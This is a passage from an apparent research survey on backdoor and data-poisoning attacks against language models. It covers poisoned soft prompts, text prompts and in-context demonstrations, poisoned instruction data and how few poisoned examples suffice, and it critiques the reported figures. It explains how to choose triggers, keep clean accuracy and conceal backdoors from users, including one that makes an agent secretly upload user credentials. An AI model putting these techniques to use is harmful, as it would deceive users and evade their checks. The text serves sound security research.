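Du and colleagues claim almost no loss of accuracy on the original task. Their figures support this for 22 of the 24 combinations, where accuracy fell by about one point at most and sometimes rose. Both exceptions are T5 on sentence-pair tasks. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4% on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and from 76.5% to 70.8% on RTE. They acknowledge the drop and guess that T5's design makes it more fragile on these tasks. T5's accuracy fell even more with the five-backdoor prompt, from 55.1% to 42.0% on SST-5, although they describe that accuracy as undamaged.

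The attack lowers accuracy on some models, but a few-shot user might well not notice. On 32 test examples, an 11-point drop is three or four extra mistakes.

A published prompt must also work on data that the attacker has not seen. Du and colleagues trained a prompt on one collection of tweets and used it to find offensive tweets in another. Accuracy stayed above 80% on all three models, and the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The attack transferred less well from short film reviews to long ones. RoBERTa was still 83.6% accurate, but the attack success rate fell to 31.1%.

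They also report high attack success rates for prompts moved to an unrelated task, but these deserve less weight. A RoBERTa prompt trained on film reviews classified 18.1% of a spam dataset correctly and had an attack success rate of 97.9%. A two-class classifier that gets most clean inputs wrong may be assigning the target class to nearly every input, with or without the trigger, and no user would keep it anyway.

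### Why 16 examples per class make it harder

Suppose an attacker has 16 positive and 16 negative film reviews and wants triggered reviews to come out positive. The attacker copies 8 negative reviews, adds the trigger and labels the copies positive. The positive class now has 24 examples and the negative class 16. (If the attacker alters the originals instead of copying them, the split is 24 to 8.)

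Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *TrojFSP*, give the general formula. With $m$ examples per class, $n$ classes, and a fraction $\alpha$ of each other class copied into the target class, the target class ends up with

$$m + m\alpha(n-1)$$

examples. With five classes and the same fraction of one half, that is 48 examples in the target class against 16 in each of the others.

This problem does not arise when the dataset is large. Du and colleagues found that about 300 poisoned reviews among 60,000 were enough for a good success rate on SST-2. If roughly half the reviews are positive, those 300 enlarge the positive class by about 1%.

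In a small training set, the model can reduce its loss just by favouring the larger class. The poisoned examples also mislead it, because a negative review with a trigger is otherwise an ordinary negative review. Until the model learns to recognise the trigger, it learns that some negative reviews count as positive. When Zheng and colleagues added more poisoned examples in tests on RoBERTa-large, the attack success rate rose and accuracy on the smaller class fell. Their plain attack, which did not correct the imbalance, succeeded on 94.1% of triggered inputs, but clean accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 78.1% for a clean prompt.

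Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, found the same pattern when they tried four older attacks with 16 examples per class. On SST-2, the clean model scored 93.5%, while the four backdoored versions scored between 50.9% and 73.8%. Two of the attacks had a 100% success rate but a clean accuracy of about 50% because, as Cai and colleagues point out, those classifiers predicted the target class every time. On TREC, which has six question types, the same two attacks left accuracy at about 16%, close to the one in six that a constant answer would get on balanced data.

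These retests may exaggerate the difficulty. EP, one of the two attacks that collapsed, is designed to change only the vector for the trigger word. Clean reviews do not contain that word, so the attack should not affect how they are classified. An accuracy of 51% suggests that something else in the retest changed the model, perhaps the extra training or poorly chosen settings.

### BadPrompt: triggers that already point to the target class

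Cai and colleagues designed BadPrompt to get more effect from each poisoned example. It starts from words that already make the model more likely to predict the target class. An arbitrary rare word has no such association at first, so training has to build the whole link from trigger to label.

The attacker first trains a clean classifier on the user's examples. The attacker then takes random combinations of words from the target class's examples, runs each combination through the classifier without the rest of the text, and keeps those the classifier most confidently places in the target class. If the target class is positive film reviews, many of these combinations are fragments of praise.

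Some of the candidates also resemble examples from the other classes, and training on them would blur the boundary between classes. For each candidate $\tau_i$, the attacker measures

$$\gamma_i = \cos\Big(h(\tau_i),\; \frac{1}{|D_{o}|}\sum_{x\in D_{o}} h(x)\Big)$$

where $h$ is the vector that the clean classifier computes for a piece of text, $D_o$ is the set of examples outside the target class, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, 20 in the main experiments, each three words long.

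No single trigger works equally well on every text, so a small trained component picks one of the 20 triggers for each input. A discrete choice has no gradient, so during training the attacker uses a weighted blend of all 20, with weights that the component learns.

Cai and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with two ways of learning a soft prompt, DART and P-tuning. Besides SST-2 and TREC, they used film reviews (MR), product reviews (CR) and sentences labelled subjective or objective (SUBJ). Each accuracy cell gives the clean model's score, then the backdoored model's.

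| Dataset | DART: clean accuracy | DART: attack success | P-tuning: clean accuracy | P-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% → 92.0% | 97.1% | 92.2% → 92.2% | 99.2% |
| MR | 88.2% → 86.5% | 98.2% | 86.7% → 85.0% | 98.1% |
| CR | 91.8% → 90.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% → 89.5% | 95.9% |
| SUBJ | 90.7% → 90.3% | 97.3% | 90.3% → 89.8% | 97.5% |
| TREC | 87.1% → 85.5% | 89.4% | 86.3% → 84.8% | 99.8% |

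Accuracy never falls by more than 2.3 points. The comparison is slightly inexact, because Cai and colleagues took the clean scores from the paper that introduced DART. The attack success rate for P-tuning on TREC is also uncertain, because the table follows their appendix, while the main paper gives 90.4%.

Both parts of the trigger selection helped. With DART on SST-2, the attack success rate fell from 97.1% to 79.5% when the attacker picked a candidate at random, and to 84.0% when the attacker kept candidates that resembled the other class. Using the single best candidate for every input worked almost as well on SST-2 as choosing one for each input, at 97.0%, but its success rate on MR was only 72.0%.

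BadPrompt is efficient because its triggers are phrases that a clean classifier already associates with the target class. Adding one to a negative review might therefore change the answer even without a backdoor. Du and colleagues checked for this effect in PPT, but Cai and colleagues do not report how often it happens with BadPrompt. It is therefore unclear how much of BadPrompt's 97% success rate comes from tampering and how much from an ordinary weakness of the model.

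### Two problems with reading BadPrompt as a prompt attack

Cai and colleagues present BadPrompt as an attack on soft prompts and assume that the attacker starts from a clean base model. But their training objective covers the base model's weights as well as the prompt's vectors. The victim therefore receives a changed copy of RoBERTa-large along with the prompt, and could detect the change by comparing the weights with the original. In the terms used here, this is prompt-based fine-tuning with a trained prompt. It shows that 32 examples can be enough to backdoor a whole model, but not that a prompt file alone can contain the backdoor.

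Some of the stated poisoning rates are also wrong. For the two-class tasks, Cai and colleagues poisoned 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of 32 training examples, and they give the rates as 6.25%, 12.5%, 18.75%, 18.75% and 18.75%. The last two should be 25% and 31.25%. They make the same error for TREC, where they poisoned up to 30 of 96 examples. A reader relying on the stated rates would think the attack needed to poison less than a fifth of the data, but the heaviest setting poisoned nearly a third.

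The main SST-2 result does not depend on heavy poisoning, since it used only 4 poisoned examples (12.5%). However, the researchers tried different numbers of poisoned examples and reported the best result for each dataset. An attacker with 32 validation examples could run the same search, but would be less certain which setting was best.

### TrojFSP: a backdoor in one vector

Zheng and colleagues kept the base model frozen and trained only the prompt, with 16 examples per class. In their scenario, the attacker is a service provider. A user sends the provider a small training set, names a public model and gets back a soft prompt of 20 vectors. The trigger is a sentence structure, which the attacker produces by running the input through a paraphrasing model, so the text contains no odd words.

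TrojFSP has three remedies for scarce data. One corrects the imbalance between classes by giving the target class's clean examples a weight $\beta$ below 1 in the training loss. The classes balance when

$$m\beta + m\alpha(n-1) = m, \quad\text{or}\quad \beta + \alpha(n-1) = 1$$

With two classes, 16 examples in each and $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of $\beta = 0.5$ balances the classes. The 16 clean positive reviews then count as 8, and the 8 poisoned copies bring the positive total back to 16, the same as the negative class. With five classes, the same $\beta$ allows the attacker only two poisoned copies from each of the other four classes.

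Another remedy deals with overfitting, where a model memorises its few training examples and does worse on new ones. When Zheng and colleagues trained all 20 vectors on poisoned data, the loss on test data was 50% to 85% higher than on the training data. They therefore put the backdoor in a single vector and left the other 19 as clean training had set them. To choose it, they multiplied each vector by a dial $\gamma_i$ and measured how much the clean loss responded when they turned the dial slightly:

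$$I_i = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \gamma_i}\right|$$

The vector with the lowest score contributes least to the user's task, so changing it does the least harm.

The last remedy adjusts attention. After plain training, the model attended about as strongly to the backdoored prompt on clean texts as on triggered ones. Zheng and colleagues added a loss term that penalises attention to the altered vector when the text is clean and rewards it when the trigger is present. The term uses the largest attention value because an average could stay low while one word still attended strongly to the vector.

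They measured the effect of adding each remedy in turn, on RoBERTa-large and SST-2:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 78.1% | – |
| Plain attack | 56.5% | 94.1% |
| Balance the classes | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Also alter only one vector | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| Also steer attention | 77.5% | 99.3% |

Balancing the classes recovered about 12 points of accuracy but reduced the attack's success rate. The drop makes sense if part of the plain attack's 94.1% success rate came from a general bias towards predicting the target class, which raises the rate whether or not the model has learned the trigger.

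Altering only one vector mainly helps preserve clean accuracy. With the other remedies in place, the attack success rate stayed above 99% however many vectors carried the backdoor, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% with one altered vector to 64.2% with all 20. A backdoor is easy to learn from 16 examples per class, but it is hard to learn without harming the prompt's performance on its intended task.

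Across five datasets and three models, the attack success rate ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. The largest model was GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion parameters. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, accuracy fell by 0.6 points but varied by more than 2 points between repeated runs, so an accuracy test could not reveal the loss.

The attack works well, but soft prompts perform poorly here even without a backdoor. A clean soft prompt scored 78.1% on SST-2, while Gao, Fisch and Chen reached 92.7% with prompt-based fine-tuning of the same model on the same number of examples. Users with 16 examples per class therefore have a good reason to prefer fine-tuning, apart from security. Zheng and colleagues also do not report how often a clean prompt predicts the target class on paraphrased inputs. It misclassified 22% of ordinary inputs, so some of the 99.3%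 would have occurred without the backdoor.

### How much does scarcity hinder the attacker?

Zheng and colleagues retested the older PPT attack on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class, which gives a rough measure of the effect of scarce data. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 90.1% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was 70.5%. Scarce data therefore lowered PPT's accuracy by about 8 points and made the attack somewhat less reliable, but did not stop it. BToP, NOTABLE and BadPrompt all did somewhat worse in the same comparison, but this is weak evidence about them because each works by changing the base model, which the retest kept frozen.

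A shortage of data limits an attacker only if they have nothing but the user's examples. Someone who publishes a soft prompt for film reviews can train it on tens of thousands of public reviews, as Du and colleagues did. A service that receives 32 examples can add public data of the same kind. Scarce data protects users most on private or unusual tasks, such as sorting a hospital's own reports, where the attacker is likely to be the service the user hired.

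Some attacks don't require the attacker to train for accuracy on clean inputs. Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, trained a vector that makes a frozen chat model produce a chosen sentence, then stored it in the model file as the embedding of a rare token. The vector enters the input only when that token appears, and the model behaves exactly as before on every other input, so the attacker needs no clean examples.

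With 10 training examples, the chat model Vicuna-7B produced the chosen sentence word for word on 999 of 1,000 triggered test inputs. Five examples worked just as well. Yang and colleagues report that a single example could be enough for a backdoor that makes the model answer in the style of a pirate. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so small classifiers are not the only models that can be backdoored with little data.

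This method tampers with the model file. A shared soft prompt cannot copy the method directly because the prompt's vectors are present in every input. In TrojFSP, Zheng and colleagues approximate a vector that is present only when the trigger is. They confine the backdoor to one vector and train the model's attention to give that vector little weight on clean texts.

### The number of poisoned examples, or their share?

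Researchers often describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Large datasets protect users by diluting the poison if an attack's success depends on that percentage, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned examples.

In the largest test, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

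They found much the same in fine-tuning. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switches the answer to German reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

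Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which quickly brings the success rate towards 1. Dataset size matters far less. Solving for $k$ at a success rate of 80% shows that a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about 17% more poisoned examples than one of 1,000.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor makes an AI agent secretly upload the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, but it often learned it from about 1,000 or more.

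The share of poisoned examples still affected concealment. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered inputs, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Something similar happened in the few-shot experiments, where the plain attacks also caused clean inputs to be classified as the target class.

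Lelle (2026) came closer to the few-shot setting in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using 546 clean examples to train LoRA add-ons as classifiers that detect attempts to hijack a chatbot through its input. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect. The backdoor's average success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20, and 100% with 25, where clean accuracy was still around 95%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 5 poisoned examples were enough for a 58% success rate. Lelle kept the clean data fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together and their effects cannot be separated.

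| Study | What the attacker trains | Training data | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Soft prompt | About 60,000 examples | 60 | 300 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Soft prompt | 32 clean examples | 4 (85% success) | 8 |
| Lelle | LoRA add-on, 1.5 billion parameters | 546 clean examples | 10 | 25 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | LoRA add-on, 4 billion parameters | 795–3,181 clean examples | Under 750 | About 1,000 |
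| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Whole model, from scratch | 6–260 billion tokens | 100 | 250 |

The number of poisoned examples needed varies far too widely across the studies to be explained by their different standards of success. Within one set-up the number may hold steady as clean data grows, but it changes with the planted behaviour, the model and the training method. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, cut the number from 90 to 20.

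For soft prompts, the evidence is mixed on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set matters more. Zheng and colleagues' tests on SST-2 allow a small comparison, although they were not designed for it. By their formula, 8 examples per class with half of one class copied gives 4 poisoned examples, a fifth of the enlarged training set, and the attack succeeded 79.8% of the time. With 16 per class and a quarter of one class copied, the 4 poisoned examples are only a ninth of the set, but the success rate was 84.9%. With 8 poisoned examples, again a fifth of the set, it rose to 99.3%. Here the number seems to matter more, although the weight on the target class also changed between these runs.

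Dilution clearly protects a soft prompt over a wider range. When Du and colleagues put about 60 poisoned reviews among 60,000, the attack's success rate was between 11% and 17%, not far above that of a clean prompt. On RoBERTa, even about 180 poisoned reviews gave a success rate of only 21.3%. The same attack reached 90.1% in the 16-example retest, even though the negative class could supply at most 16 poisoned reviews. The retest used a larger version of RoBERTa, which may explain some of the gap.

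Repetition is another likely reason. Few-shot learners see the same examples many times, and Cai and colleagues trained their clean models for 20 or 30 passes. With eight poisoned examples and 30 passes, a model encounters the trigger 240 times, and the training set is so small that nearly every step includes a poisoned example. In pre-training, the poisoned documents are scattered among millions of others. One hypothesis from the pre-training study is that a backdoor's success depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison, which would fit both results. Testing this for soft prompts would require varying the clean data while holding the number of steps fixed, which none of these studies did.

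The pre-training result therefore applies most directly to the base model. It implies that an attacker who plants a few hundred documents in the training text could affect a model that few-shot users later download, if the backdoor survives the training in between. The figure of 250 does not indicate how many examples an attacker must alter in a user's own small dataset. Even the fine-tuning formula fits poorly at that size. For a dataset of 32 examples, it predicts that an attacker needs about 24 poisoned ones to reach an 80% success rate, but TrojFSP reached 99.3% with eight.

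## Backdoors in text prompts and worked examples

Users can read text prompts and demonstrations, unlike soft prompts, and check them for tampering. The obvious sign is a wrong label, because the few-shot attacks on soft prompts relabel triggered examples as the target class, but attackers can avoid using wrong labels.

### ProAttack: the template as the trigger

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presented ProAttack, which uses the template's wording as the trigger and leaves every label correct. Suppose an attacker has 16 positive and 16 negative reviews and wants to force the answer "positive". The attacker puts six of the positive reviews in the template "All in all, it was ___." and the other 26 reviews in "It was ___." The longer template appears only with positive reviews, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to answer "positive" to this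 wording, whatever the review says. It then tends to classify a negative review in the same template as positive.

The training objective is the usual one, except that every poisoned example really belongs to the target class. Checking the labels therefore reveals nothing, but reading the templates might, because six of the 32 examples are worded differently and all six belong to one class. A user who collects plain texts and puts them all in one template removes the trigger, even unknowingly. The attacker therefore has to supply examples with the templates already attached, or train the classifier and hand it over.

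The backdoor is harder to use than to plant, because whoever runs the classifier normally controls the template. If they choose the trigger template, nearly every input gets the target class, and they will soon notice. If they choose the ordinary one, an outsider can only put the trigger wording in the input text, and the ordinary template will still surround it. Zhao and colleagues swapped one template for the other in their tests, so their results do not show whether the backdoor would work for an outsider.

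### How well ProAttack works with few examples

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on five datasets. Most of the datasets had 16 examples per class, and OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, had 24. The attack success rate was above 90% in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and 83.5% in the other. These are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers chose the number of poisoned examples, between 4 and 10, that gave the highest success rate for each combination.

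The results with exactly six poisoned examples are more uneven:

| Dataset | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 100% | 96.2% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 77.8% | 34.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 91.5% | 59.8% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| MR (film reviews) | 90.4% | 82.0% | 99.8% | 63.8% |
| TREC (question types) | 99.3% | 99.5% | 48.3% | 95.4% |

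Zhao and colleagues emphasise that six poisoned examples gave GPT-Neo a success rate above 95% on four datasets. The count is correct, but their list wrongly includes MR, where the rate was 63.8%, and leaves out CoLA. XLNet also passed 95% on four datasets, but BERT and RoBERTa each did so on only one.

Some of the high scores come from classifiers that are too inaccurate on clean text to be useful. With six poisoned examples, XLNet's accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews was 56.1%, compared with 76.4% for a clean model trained with a prompt. RoBERTa's accuracy on TREC was 45.0%, compared with 82.6%. Even in the best-case results, accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 combinations, and the average change was a loss of 2.6 points.

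An imbalance between the classes probably explains part of this loss. The attacks on soft prompts make the target class too large by adding poisoned copies to it, whereas ProAttack shrinks the target class among examples in the ordinary template. If the attacker moves 6 of 16 positive reviews to the trigger template, 10 positive and 16 negative reviews remain in the ordinary one. If the attacker moves 10, only 6 positive reviews remain, and the model can reduce its training loss by predicting "negative" more often for the ordinary template. RoBERTa's results on SST-2 fit this explanation, as its clean accuracy was 85.8% with two poisoned examples and 64.5% with ten.

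### Why accuracy rose on CoLA

GPT-Neo's results on CoLA seem to contradict this. Zhao and colleagues report that the model's clean accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.4% after they poisoned the training data. It would be strange for a backdoor to improve the classifier, and such a backdoor would appeal to attackers.

Most of the 14.4-point gain comes from the choice of baseline. The model that scored 56.0% was trained without a prompt. A clean model trained with a prompt scored 68.1%, so using a prompt accounts for 12.1 points of the gain. The poisoned examples account for at most 2.3 points, or about 24 of the 1,044 test sentences.

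Even those 24 sentences may not reflect better judgement of grammar. Roughly 69% of the sentences in CoLA's public validation set are grammatical, so a classifier that always answered "grammatical" would score about 69%. The four poisoned models scored between 68.7% and 71.2%, although the clean prompted ones ranged from 60.6% to 72.1%. If the target class was "ungrammatical", moving some of its examples to the trigger template would have pushed the models towards answering "grammatical" in the ordinary template, which would raise accuracy on this dataset but lower it on a balanced one. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but Zhao and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

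### TrojLLM: a poisoned prompt for a model behind an interface

People who use a model through a company's interface cannot change its weights, but they can look for a better prompt, and some websites offer ready-made ones. In *TrojLLM*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who uploads a poisoned text prompt to such a site. Like any customer, the attacker can only send text to the model and read its answers, but they also have 16 labelled examples per class.

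The attack searches automatically, by trial and error, first for a prompt that classifies well, then for a trigger that works with that prompt, and finally for extra prompt words that make the trigger stronger. Searching for everything at once did much worse. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, it gave 76.1% accuracy and a 52.9% attack success rate, compared with 93.7% and 96.7% for the staged search.

Most of this success comes from the trigger alone, which worked on between 86.7% and 96.1% of inputs with a clean prompt, across five datasets and two models. In the terms used here, it is then an adversarial trigger, because nothing has been planted in the model or the prompt. Poisoning the prompt raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points on average, and by more when the trigger was short. On AG News, a trigger of two tokens (words or pieces of words) succeeded 70.3% of the time with a clean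 prompt and 94.4% after the attacker added two tokens to the prompt.

Xue and colleagues also tested single-token triggers on eight models with SST-2. The success rate ranged from 88.2% on Llama 2 to 99.9% on GPT-3, with 96.8% on GPT-4. It fell by only about one point on average when the interface returned answers without probabilities. However, several of the triggers are words of approval. If the target class was "positive", adding such a word to a short review changes its meaning, so even a correct classifier might change its answer.

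The poisoned prompts are strings of unrelated words. They look odd, but so do many prompts from non-malicious automatic searches. Low accuracy would be a better warning. With the poisoned prompt, GPT-4 scored 87.9% on clean reviews, lower than the much smaller RoBERTa-large. In *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a later model, scored 98.4% on the same dataset with demonstrations instead. A user who tried a few ordinary alternatives would probably have dropped the poisoned prompt because it was less accurate.

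### In-context learning with a backdoored model

With in-context learning, a backdoor must either already be in the model or arrive with the demonstrations. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied the first case. The attacker chooses one task to corrupt, such as sorting reviews, but does not know how users will phrase it, which label words they will use or which demonstrations they will write. The model should also stay useful for other tasks, because people use the same model for many of them.

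The attacker fine-tunes an existing model on clean and triggered examples of the chosen task, all in one format, and minimises

$$L(\hat{\theta}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is the mixed training set, in which every triggered example is labelled with the target class. The original weights are $\theta$ and the new ones are $\hat{\theta}$. The first term trains the model on the task and the backdoor together. The second penalises distance from the original weights, to protect the model's other abilities. In a separate comparison, this penalty also helped the backdoor work with prompts that the attacker had not used.

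Kandpal and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters and tested them with four demonstrations in a format absent from the poisoned training data. The attack success rates were:

| Corrupted task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| AG News (4 classes) | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| TREC (6 classes) | 59% | 37% | 100% |
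| DBPedia (14 classes) | 2% | 9% | 81% |

The attack was unreliable on the smaller models, but on the largest it succeeded at least 81% of the time on three of the four tasks. Some of the AG News figures overstate its success, because the untampered 2.7-billion-parameter model already gave the target class for 40% of the same inputs.

The largest model's backdoor was also the most robust to changes in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues wrote 12 new prompts for sorting reviews, with different formats and label words, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% on all of them. Success rates varied more for the smaller models. Trying several prompts and keeping the most accurate one left the user more vulnerable, because accuracy and attack success rose together. The most accurate prompt for each model also had nearly the highest attack success rate. This is probably because the attacker tied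 the backdoor to the task, so a prompt that gets the model to do the task well also makes the backdoor more effective.

Kandpal and colleagues did weaken the backdoor with one kind of demonstration, which contained the trigger but kept the correct label. The attack's success rate fell on all three models, though least on the largest. This helps only a user who already knows the trigger.

The attack also damaged some of the models' other abilities. After Kandpal and colleagues planted the SST-2 backdoor in the largest model, its German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 28.5 to 11.8. Someone who used the model only to sort reviews wouldn't notice the drop, but general users would be unlikely to choose a model that translates so poorly.

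### Poisoned demonstrations with a clean model

An attacker who controls the demonstrations can plant a backdoor without changing the model. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* with ICLAttack, which applies the idea of ProAttack to in-context learning. The attacker adds a trigger sentence to some demonstrations of the target class and leaves their labels correct. A model that continues the pattern may then assign the target class to any new input that ends with the same sentence. A second version uses the template's wording as the trigger.

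The prompts had around 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of which carried the trigger. On OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, the trigger sentence produced the target class for 85.2% to 100% of inputs across three datasets, usually with little change in clean accuracy. On Falcon-180B, the largest model tested, the rate was 86.6%. Without poisoned demonstrations, the same sentence produced the target class in under 3% of cases on the three OPT models that Zhao and colleagues checked, so the poisoned demonstrations caused nearly all of the effect.

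The attack's success depends heavily on where the trigger is. On the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, the success rate was 99.8% when the trigger sentence came at the end of each text, 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% in random positions. An attacker who writes the input can put the sentence last, but an application that adds a signature or disclaimer after the user's text could accidentally disrupt the attack. A rare word at the end was less effective than a sentence, with success rates between 23.1% and 85.0%.

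Zhao and colleagues describe a spam filter whose users can submit messages but cannot see the demonstrations. Anyone able to rewrite the demonstrations could probably also change the filter's instructions or output, so a subtle backdoor may give them little extra power. The attack makes more sense against software that picks demonstrations from a pool outsiders can add to. Even then, the attacker needs the software to select several poisoned items at once, which was an assumption of these tests.

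The results were also hard to reproduce. When Ren and colleagues ran ICLAttack on SST-2 with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, they measured a success rate of 33.7%, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 97.9%. On AG News with GPT-J, Ren and colleagues measured 26.3%, compared with the reported 94.4%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the choice of demonstrations, which could explain gaps this large.

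### Do stronger models resist?

Ren and colleagues also ran the attack on newer models. These are their results on SST-2, without any defence:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 87.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 7.2% |

On AG News, the success rate was 5.6% for GPT-3.5 and 11.8% for GPT-4o. Ordinary mistakes could account for much of these low rates. In the earlier paper on ICLAttack, Zhao and colleagues reported a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4, but in that test they changed the answers in the demonstrations and used biased instructions to corrupt a summarising task. The result therefore provides little evidence about poisoned demonstrations with correct labels.

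Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why such attacks work, and it suggests a reason for the resistance that they do not discuss. They suppose that a model draws two ideas from poisoned demonstrations, the intended task and the attacker's rule, and that its answer depends on which it finds more likely. The attack's probability of success is at most $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ measures how strongly the demonstrations favour the task:

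$$R \;\propto\; \frac{P(\text{task})}{P(\text{rule})} \cdot \left(\frac{P(t \mid \tilde{x}, \text{task})}{P(t \mid \tilde{x}, \text{rule})}\right)^{m} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{task})}{P(y \mid x, \text{rule})}\right)^{n}$$

There are $m$ poisoned demonstrations $\tilde{x}$ with label $t$ and $n$ clean demonstrations $x$ with label $y$. Each poisoned demonstration with the wrong label reduces $R$ sharply, because that label is very unlikely under the task. A poisoned demonstration with the correct label is only weak evidence for the rule, because the task and the rule both predict that label.

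How weak the effect is depends on how good the model is at the task. Suppose the rule predicts the label with certainty, while the task predicts it with probability 0.8 because the model is only moderately good at it. Six poisoned demonstrations then multiply $R$ by $0.8^6$, or about 0.26, which substantially favours the attack. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the factor is about 0.89 and the demonstrations have little effect.

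This would explain why attacks with correct labels succeed less often as models get better at the task, but it cannot be the full explanation. Falcon-180B and GPT-3.5 had almost the same accuracy on SST-2, yet the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on Falcon-180B and 6.9% of the time on GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, which may make it less likely to adopt an accidental pattern. Nobody has tested this by comparing one model before and after such training.

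More capable models are not safer against every kind of poisoned demonstration. Ren and colleagues also tested BadChain, an attack that inserts an extra step into worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B copied the extra step in 98.3% of triggered problems and reached the attacker's answer in 69.1%. The older Llama 2 7B copied the step in 86.3% but reached the attacker's answer in only 8.3%, probably because it was worse at carrying out the altered calculation. BadChain's demonstrations show the extra step openly, so a person who read them could catch it.

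TrojLLM's high success rate on GPT-4 is also compatible with GPT-4o's resistance to ICLAttack because the two attacks use the model differently. TrojLLM queries the model repeatedly until it finds a trigger that works, while ICLAttack uses a fixed sentence and depends on the model learning its meaning from the prompt. An attacker who can query the model in advance therefore has a considerable advantage.

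### What the attacker has to control

The attacks on readable text differ greatly in what they require, and the size of the largest model tested is a poor indicator of how dangerous an attack is.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What has to happen at run time | Largest or newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack | Examples with templates attached, or a trained classifier | The input arrives in the trigger template | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
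| TrojLLM | A text prompt | The input contains the trigger | GPT-4 |
| Kandpal and colleagues | The base model | The input contains the trigger | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters |
| ICLAttack | Several demonstrations | The input ends with the trigger | Falcon-180B, and GPT-4o with little success |

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists other ways to backdoor current models. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a system prompt without access to training data, and a backdoor in a shared LoRA add-on can survive after a user merges it with harmless ones. Some trust benchmarks now also test poisoned demonstrations.

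Developers train many current models on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, before releasing them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often collect this data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find it difficult to vet. An attacker who slips in a few examples needs no access to the model, the prompt or the demonstrations.

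### Poisoned instruction data

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested what such an attacker could do with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen 3 series of 2025. The aim was to make a model include a chosen name, place, animal or year in its answers whenever a user asked for a certain kind of text, such as a poem. The request itself activates the behaviour, so the attacker need not add a trigger.

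As with ProAttack, a check for wrong answers would not detect the backdoor, because a poem that mentions Guatemala is still a valid poem. The behaviour rarely appeared in other tasks (about 0.5% on average), and scores on three standard tests changed by about one point on average.

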